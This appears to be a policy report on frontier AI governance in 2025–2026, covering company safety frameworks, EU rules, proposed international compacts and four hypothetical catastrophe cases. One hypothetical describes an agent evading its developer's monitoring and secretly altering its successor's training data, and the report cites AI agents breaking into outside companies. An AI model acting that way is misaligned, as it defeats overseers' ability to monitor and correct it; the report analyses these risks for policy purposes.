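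The scores measure documents, so a careful company that publishes little will score lower than a careless one that writes well. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they checked whether a company had a given process, not whether the process was good. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third. The scores describe the frameworks as they stood in 2025. SaferAI has since updated its public ratings, in July 2026.

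Two companies rewrote their frameworks during the study, and both weakened them in places without a clear explanation. Google DeepMind had defined one danger level partly by whether a model could double the pace of AI progress seen in 2020–2024. The new version refers only to "historical rates". xAI's draft had contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber ability, and in August it published a final framework without them. Companies are expected to give reasons under the Seoul text. xAI may have had a good reason, but it did not give one.

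### Grading what companies do

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, assesses companies on more than their frameworks. Its July 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators, including test results, security incidents, whistleblower protection and research. Staff gathered evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew, and the institute averaged their grades.

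Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. In the section on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, the best grade was a D+.

The table sets these grades beside the 2025 scores and the voluntary schemes each company has joined.

| Company | Framework promised in Seoul | Hiroshima report | EU Code | Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | Future of Life Institute, 2026 |
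|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published | Yes | Signed | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | Published | Yes | Signed | 33% | C |
| Google DeepMind | Published | Yes | Signed | 20% | C |
| Meta | Published | No | Refused | 21% | D+ |
| Z.ai | Not published | No | No public position | – | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Never promised | No | No public position | – | D- |
| xAI | Published | No | Safety chapter only | 16% | F |
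| DeepSeek | Never promised | No | No public position | – | F |
| Mistral | Not published | No | Signed | – | F |

The grades call for some caution because the institute had to assume that companies' official reports were true, and it could not assess matters that companies rarely disclose, such as how they protect model parameters. Reviewers could also weight the indicators as they liked. A few indicators measure agreement with the institute more than safety, such as whether a company answered its survey or endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. Still, both assessments put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top despite using different methods, which makes that part of the ranking fairly credible.

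Mistral signed the full EU Code, which requires a safety framework from any signatory whose model poses systemic risk, but it has not published one. It may have given one to the AI Office in confidence, or it may have had no model that required one, but the public cannot tell. Its F for safety frameworks is based on what it has published, so the grade is weaker evidence of what the company does internally.

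Earlier promises had a mixed record too. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study in which companies did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing their models' parameters. Securing parameters matters far more for preventing catastrophic harm, but it is also more expensive and harder for outsiders to verify.

### The retreat from promises to pause

The most important change since Seoul is that companies have weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached their red lines. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had all done so by mid-2026. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic removed its unilateral commitment in February 2026, though Stelling and colleagues credit it with explaining the change at length.

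Companies can argue that this is consistent with the Seoul text, which lets them define thresholds using any "relevant risk factors". If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model, one more may add little risk. But the text's commitment not to deploy a model above the threshold has no exception for competition.

Companies have a reasonable concern that a developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. Anthropic and OpenAI have said they support having the option of a pause, provided that leading companies in several countries, including the US and China, stop at the same time and can verify that the others have stopped. Nobody has defined what would trigger such a pause or who would decide when it was over.

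### Whether EU rules changed behaviour elsewhere

CSET suggested in July 2025 that the EU Code's safety chapter might shape expectations for frontier developers worldwide, and some evidence suggests that it has. The Future of Life Institute reports that five American developers, counting Google DeepMind, published or updated fuller frameworks as EU and US deadlines approached. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework that refers to both the AI Act and California's law. Even Meta, which refused to sign the Code, now promises to publish a specification of how its models should behave, very similar to what the Code requires signatories to give the AI Office.

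The timing makes it hard to give the EU most of the credit. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first such policy to September 2023, nearly two years before the Code. Much of the Code also described things companies were already doing, or at least writing about. In April 2025 Stelling and a different group of researchers compared company documents with the Code's third draft and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of its safety measures. They were looking for precedents and did not assess compliance. California's law also arrived in the same period, so an American company that rewrote its framework in late 2025 could have been responding to that law or to the Code.

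Other evidence suggests that the Code had limited effect on companies' practices. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents, although the Code it had signed commits it to do so within days. DeepSeek and Alibaba have taken no public position on the Code and have published no framework. After the Act's duties came into force, the leading signatories loosened their promises to pause.

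The EU rules probably changed what companies document more than what they are prepared to give up. That could shift, since nearly all of this evidence predates August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine them. Judging by Anthropic's two documents, a developer might instead satisfy regulators with a compliance paper and keep its main policy free to change. Stelling and colleagues had to choose one of the two to assess, and chose the main policy because it was more comprehensive.

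### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

If companies will only stop together, governments have to arrange it. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an agreement called the Manchester Compact, which he wants the G20 countries to sign at their summit in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails:

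- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third promises largely repeat what companies accepted in Seoul, but governments would be making them, including that of China, which belongs to the G20 but not to the network of institutes. The first, that people will stay in control of AI, is much harder to keep because engineers do not yet know how to do so for the systems that worry Burnham most. In a letter that Burnham cited, Britain's AI Security Institute wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according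 to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

The proposal so far contains no thresholds or penalties. Some detail may come soon. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that the institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham accepts that the world cannot wait until the Manchester summit to act.

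The United States is the main obstacle to a compact. In September President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Most frontier developers are based in the United States, so a compact without it would bind few of the companies that matter. Those companies might still find common rules on incidents and outside checks useful, and several of their leaders have asked for some kind of coordinated slowdown.

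### The UN's panel and dialogue

India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, had already called for a global AI compact at the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025. His proposal included human oversight and bans on criminal and terrorist uses.

The United Nations, which has the widest membership, created two bodies for AI through its General Assembly in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits each year without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments, companies and others, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can set rules for developers or inspect models.

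Their main advantage is that they include countries the other arrangements leave out. Business Standard's *An AI compact* cites a UN finding that seven countries take part in all the major AI governance initiatives, while more than 100 take part in none. A pandemic started with an AI model's help would reach those countries too, but they have no say in how much risk a developer may accept. The panel could at least give them an account of that risk that is independent of the companies and their host governments.

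## How far these instruments cover catastrophic harm

Whether the law, the Code of Practice or a voluntary promise would help prevent a catastrophe depends on how the catastrophe happens. The four cases below are invented, although the one about a runaway agent resembles the break-ins of 2026.

### A downloadable model and a biological weapon

A developer trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and publishes its weights. Eight months later, a small group downloads the model, trains it to stop refusing requests, and asks it why their attempts to grow a pathogen keep failing.

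The developer's main duty arises before publication. Article 55 requires it to assess and reduce the risk, and a signatory to the Code must test for biological dangers, in most cases with outside evaluators. Refusals and filters offer little protection because the group can remove them. The developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, though the group might restore some of that knowledge by training the model on published papers. The developer can also withhold the parameters at first, which the Code's safety chapter, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, lists as an example of a safeguard but does not require.

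The AI Office gets the developer's report by the day of release, or up to three weeks later if the Office trusts the developer's good faith. An official who finds a serious fault in the third week can still press the developer to cut off access if the model runs only on the developer's servers, but it is too late for that if the parameters were made public at release.

The European Commission can ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but a recall works only on people who cooperate. If 50,000 people had downloaded the model and 99% of them deleted it on request, 500 copies would remain, and any group planning an attack would presumably keep its copy. A developer that later learns its safety argument was wrong can therefore do little about a model it has already published.

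A ban on publishing the most capable models would prevent this, but it would also make it harder for others to build on them. Willison (2026) describes an open letter from the summer of 2026 that defends open models as part of a long tradition of building on existing technology. Anthropic did not sign it and warned of biological and cyber misuse, but said it had never advocated a ban. A compulsory delay would be less restrictive. The developer could offer the model through its own servers for six months, study how people misuse it, and then decide whether to publish. The delay would not reveal every danger, since some misuse becomes possible only once the safeguards are gone, but it would give the AI Office time to read the report.

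### An agent out of control inside its developer

A company uses an unreleased agent to write and test code for its next model. The agent finds that it finishes tasks faster when it evades the monitoring software. It starts altering its successor's training data so that the successor will do the same, and no one outside the company notices either behaviour.

Outsiders noticed the real break-ins. OpenAI's agents entered at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

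The Commission thinks a developer's duties begin with pre-training, though lawyers dispute this for unreleased models. A signatory to the Code must also isolate the model, test it during development and check the training data for signs of tampering. But the company does these checks itself, and in this case the agent has learned to evade the monitoring that the company relies on.

The company might also not have to report the sabotage. It has killed nobody and disrupted no critical infrastructure, so it is probably not a serious incident under the Act, though a cautious company might report it as a cybersecurity breach under the Code. If it doesn't, the AI Office may first see signs of the sabotage in the successor's Model Report, which must cover developments that materially change the risks, such as the model's written reasoning becoming harder to follow.

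The last defence is to shut the agent down. The Act requires that people be able to stop a high-risk system, but nothing in the Code specifically requires a company to show that it can stop its most capable models. In September the US congressman Ted Lieu asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to certify that the company could turn off its models and agents "now and in the future", according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). A certificate would prove little without a realistic test, but it seems reasonable to demand one before a company lets an agent work on its successor.

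### A hostile state steals the weights

An intelligence service could bribe an engineer and copy a model's parameters two months before release. Article 55 of the Act requires adequate cybersecurity. Under the Code, the company must encrypt the parameters, decrypt them only into temporary memory, keep a register of every device that holds a copy, and vet its staff.

The Code's security requirements cover insiders such as a bribed engineer, but they do not expressly require companies to plan for an attacker with the full resources of a state. A company must bring in outside security reviewers only if its own expertise is inadequate. Its Model Report to the AI Office must describe its security measures and explain how far they follow recognised guidance, such as a report on securing model weights by the American research organisation RAND.

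The company must report the theft within five days of learning of it. The AI Office cannot retrieve the stolen copy. The thieves can remove the safeguards and use the model in secret, and the Commission has no provider left that it could order to act.

Leading developers take the danger seriously. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic has postponed pre-training its next model from November to January, partly to protect the model's weights better. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, but it suggests that the company thought its existing protection was not good enough for the next model. Few developers are likely to be better protected.

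### An armed force deploys a model

A European army builds a targeting system on a commercial general-purpose model and lets it choose targets when communications fail. During a tense exercise, the system mistakes a neighbour's aircraft for an attack and opens fire, starting a war.

The Act has no requirements for the targeting system, because Article 2(3) excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 24* shows that the exclusion covers private contractors as well as public bodies. The legislators based it on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to the member states, and on the special character of defence policy. They considered international law the better framework for the use of lethal force.

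The exclusion was contentious while the law was still a draft. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a rights organisation, drew attention to a compromise text from the Slovenian presidency of the Council that exempted systems "developed or used exclusively for military or national security purposes" (ECNL (2022)). *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that the final exclusion contradicts earlier Court of Justice rulings and that a future ruling could narrow it. National security is also hard to separate in practice from public security, which the Act covers. For example, a police force that borrows an army's surveillance system to investigate ordinary crime has to follow the Act.

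According to an analysis on Verfassungsblog, EU data protection law still covers AI used for security unless the system processes no personal data, or only data about people outside the EU. That may protect a citizen under surveillance by an intelligence agency, but it does little about a weapon that selects aircraft as targets.

The exemption in Article 2(3) refers to systems, so it does not cover the model inside the targeting system. If the model's developer also sells it to civilian customers in the EU, the developer keeps all its duties on systemic risk, including assessing whether the model could escape control or help with a cyberattack. But neither the Act nor the Code requires the developer to assess whether an army has given the model too much authority, and the AI Office could not inspect the army's system.

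That leaves the army's own rules, international law and the developer's terms of sale. A dispute in the United States showed that the terms can matter. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or for weapons that act without human control, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk". TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees urged the two companies to resist similar pressure, while both were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. One supplier's refusal is therefore a weak safeguard if the army can go to another.

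The Commission's AI Office should not check military AI, because governments would not let it examine their weapons, and covering military AI might have stopped the law from passing. Another independent body may still need to check military AI.

### The four cases beside a biased hiring tool

| Case | Duty | When it applies | Who checks | What could stop the harm | What is left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
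| Downloadable model helps make a biological weapon | Assess and reduce the risk | Before publication | Developer, usually outside evaluators; AI Office reads the report | Cleaning the training data; not publishing | Copies already downloaded |
| Agent escapes control inside its developer | Test and isolate the model | From pre-training, in the Commission's view | Developer | Isolation, monitoring, shutdown | Sabotage that harms no outsider |
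| State steals the weights | Protect the parameters; report theft | Until publication or deletion | Developer; AI Office reads the report | Encryption, restricted access, vetting | Attackers the company did not plan for; use after the theft |
| Armed force deploys a model | None for the military system | – | The armed force | Terms of sale, military rules, international law | Nearly everything |
| CV-sorting tool marks down women | Test for bias, monitor, correct | From 2 December 2027 | Provider; public authority | Correction, withdrawal, compensation | Older tools whose design does not change |

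The hiring tool's provider also certifies its own product, so independent checking before sale is rare in everyday cases too. But an authority that intervenes after the harm can still protect later applicants by having the tool corrected. In the other four cases, it is too late by then to help most of the victims.

### No licence before release

Unlike the maker of a new medicine, the developer of a general-purpose model does not need official approval before releasing it, however dangerous the model may be. The developer decides for itself whether the risk is acceptable, and the Commission would have to issue an order to prevent the release.

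Experts favour checks before release. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 specialists in fields ranging from biological weapons to discrimination on 27 possible measures. Three stood out:

- reporting safety incidents and sharing information on security;
- audits by outsiders before release;
- risk assessments before release.

The Code includes a version of each. The survey recorded what the experts believed would work, which is weaker evidence than a trial, but people who worry about such different harms favoured similar measures.

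A licence would make the audit a condition of sale. It would help most with the downloadable model, because an official could refuse permission before the weights were published. It would do much less about the runaway agent and the theft, because both happen before anyone applies for a licence to sell. The army would not need a licence. The AI Office, whose safety team had 38 people in July, would also have to judge each model before release, and an official who approved a model that later caused a disaster would share the blame. These are reasons to start with the few most capable models, or with those whose developers want to publish the weights.

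### Models kept out of the EU

The Commission's strongest threat is to exclude a model from the European market. The threat works on companies that want European customers, but exclusion does not protect Europeans from a model that remains on sale elsewhere. Someone in another country could still use it to design a pathogen that reaches the EU.

A developer that never offers its model in the EU, or withdraws it to avoid the rules, mostly escapes the Act. Strict rules could in theory drive developers away, though the EU market is large and most leading American developers have stayed and signed the Code. For developers outside the Act's reach, the Commission must rely on the law where the developer is based, on voluntary promises, or on its contacts with other governments. In 2025, the chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter urged the AI Office to use what it learns from companies'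 reports much more actively in international forums, while protecting trade secrets. This could help American or Chinese regulators ask better questions, though it would not give the AI Office authority over a laboratory in California.

### Too weak, or strong enough

People who work on AI safety often argue that the EU's rules are too weak, because the company that gains most from a release also decides whether to go ahead. Testing can fail, monitoring can miss things, and a fine cannot undo a catastrophe. The drafting chairs called their chapter the best framework of its kind in the world, but wrote that some legal gaps remained. They wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and a separate team to follow developments in frontier AI, which was "nobody's job".

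According to Soares, the Commission held in September 2026 that its rules were enough. It can make a good case, since few other regulators can test a model with its safeguards removed, demand its recall and fine its developer.

The Commission is largely right about a model that runs on its developer's servers and is on sale in the EU, provided the Commission acts quickly. But its powers depend on a provider that can still carry out its orders, and nobody can do so for published or stolen weights. The law doesn't cover the armed force at all. The powers may be adequate for the runaway agent if the courts accept the Commission's view of when duties begin and the AI Office finds out that something is wrong.

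### Speculative dangers and present harms

Many digital rights advocates worry instead that talk of pandemics and rogue AI, which may never come, draws attention away from people whom AI already harms. When a biased hiring tool denies a woman a job interview, the harm is real and can be explained without a theory of superintelligence. Developers may even welcome debate about catastrophe, since it makes their products sound powerful and leaves less time for questions about discrimination or surveillance.

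The timetable partly supports this complaint. The duties on systemic risk are already enforceable, while those that protect the job applicant will not be for another year. The Code also gives priority to four risks that every signatory must assess. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists these separately from risks to fundamental rights. A company has to include discrimination only if it concludes that its model poses a systemic risk of that kind.

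It is less clear that one concern crowded out the other, since fear of biological weapons had little to do with the postponement of the high-risk rules. Loss of control is also no longer purely speculative, because AI agents have broken into real companies, though those incidents were far from catastrophic.

However, the two kinds of supervision compete for staff. Since July the AI Office has supervised many ordinary AI systems as well as the most capable models, and an investigator who spends the autumn on escaped agents cannot spend it on a discriminatory chatbot. Hiring more staff and finishing the standards on time would help the job applicant more than dropping the frontier rules, which would not protect her any sooner.

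### What the rules cost

Companies such as Meta, and some governments, argue that the rules will hold back European AI. The argument is strongest for developers just above the compute threshold, because testing a model costs roughly the same whether the company is large or small. Training with 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s running at half speed, which costs about €11 million at an assumed price of €2 per hour. If a full assessment cost €2 million, it would add about 18% to the cost of that training, but less than 0.4% for a developer that used 50 times as much computation. The assessment could therefore burden a young French or German company far more than OpenAI.

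The drafting chairs wrote the safety chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it, and they wanted the Commission to update the threshold. The Code also allows simpler compliance for smaller firms. This approach addresses much of the cost problem without weakening the duties of frontier providers. It is also risky because a small company's model can be dangerous, particularly if anyone can download it.

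Some drawbacks of regulation don't appear in a budget. A company may delay its product's launch in Europe, or decide not to publish a useful open model because it couldn't withdraw the model later. Withholding the model might be a loss for researchers but still be the right outcome if the model could help someone make a weapon.

### Amodei's outline and the employees' letter

People who build the models have made the most detailed proposals to go further. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei described political institutions as slow. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory testing for cyber risks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

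On 28 July employees of the leading developers published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (CNN, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026). Willison gives the number of signatories as 1,324. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the aim as tools for slowing development if it ever becomes necessary, although the headlines made the letter sound like a call to slow down at once.

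The case for early work on tools to coordinate a slowdown is that nobody can invent them during a crisis. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues that without groundwork, companies and governments will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods. The letter's weakness is that its central request leaves open what should trigger a slowdown and who would order it. Under the Act, the Commission can act against one provider's model, but it has no mechanism for slowing every developer at once.

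Amodei gave more detail on 30 November in an outline for American legislation. The table compares its five elements with the nearest EU rules.

| Amodei's outline | Nearest EU rule |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments that cover internal training and use as well as release | Risk assessment under Article 55, with a dispute about unreleased models |
| Mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders | Outside evaluators under the Code, with exceptions; the developer chooses them |
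| Evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's | No permanent evaluators; the Commission can demand such access for a particular evaluation |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | None |
| Power to block training or deployment if safeguards do not keep up with abilities | Power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but no express power to stop training |

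The wait would be the biggest departure from EU law. Suppose a developer completes a new model every 122 days and cannot start on the next one until the latest model is allowed to help build it. A 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 212 days and cut output from three new models a year to 1.7. The real effect would be smaller, since engineers could keep working with an older model during the wait.

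InfoCom reports that Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself. That is about ten business days, half the time the Code considers appropriate for most dangerous-capability tests. The company could begin testing before training ends, but two weeks leaves little time to deal with an unexpected result.

Of the four cases, Amodei's outline would help most with the runaway agent, because somebody outside the company's chain of command might notice the altered training data. It could also stop developers from training models they could not protect from theft. It would do less about smaller downloadable models, and none of its five elements concerns armed forces.

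### Objections to pacing

David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, says the leading companies can slow down whenever they like. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes him telling Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead", since they have a duopoly at the frontier. In his view they already have good reasons to be careful, because customers dislike unpredictable products and a damaging cyberattack would expose the companies to huge legal claims.

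Anthropic's delay shows that Sacks is partly right, since the company needed no one's permission. But a voluntary slowdown is hard to sustain. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If only one slows down, it loses much of its lead and the world gets the dangerous model anyway. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest developers had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. They signed a voluntary accord at the White House later that month, but *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) points out that there was still no new law eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

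Liability is also a poor substitute for prevention if the damage exceeds everything the company owns. Amodei wants both liability and prevention. Under his outline, a company that followed the new rules would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness, and individual states could set stricter rules.

Sacks also calls the November outline "regulatory capture", meaning large companies are asking for rules they can afford and their smaller rivals cannot. He says the fixed costs would be unworkable for the many small custom models that businesses use. This is a fair objection to a rule covering every model, and a good reason to limit the duties to the most capable ones. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, because people can download and alter them. A rule could use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which small models to include, though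 someone would have to pay for the tests.

Another objection is that China would not join. Amodei proposes slowing China down as well, by blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment and cutting off Chinese access to data centres abroad. He thinks this would protect the American lead and give companies time to be careful. It might, but it would also make an agreement with China harder to reach, and a slowdown that depends on the American lead could last only until China caught up.

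Others think the outline is far too mild. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). If nobody knows how to control such a system, a 90-day wait and a risk report only postpone the problem. Amodei replies that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes it can be built safely. His argument depends mostly on the last reason, for which outsiders have the least evidence.

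In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports much of the outline but doubts that it would constrain companies in practice. A company could satisfy a reporting rule by writing a document for the purpose, and evaluators inside the laboratories do not yet seem to get the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised. The power to block training would be the hardest element to satisfy with paperwork alone. That power would have to belong to a government with authority over the developer, which for most frontier models means the United States.
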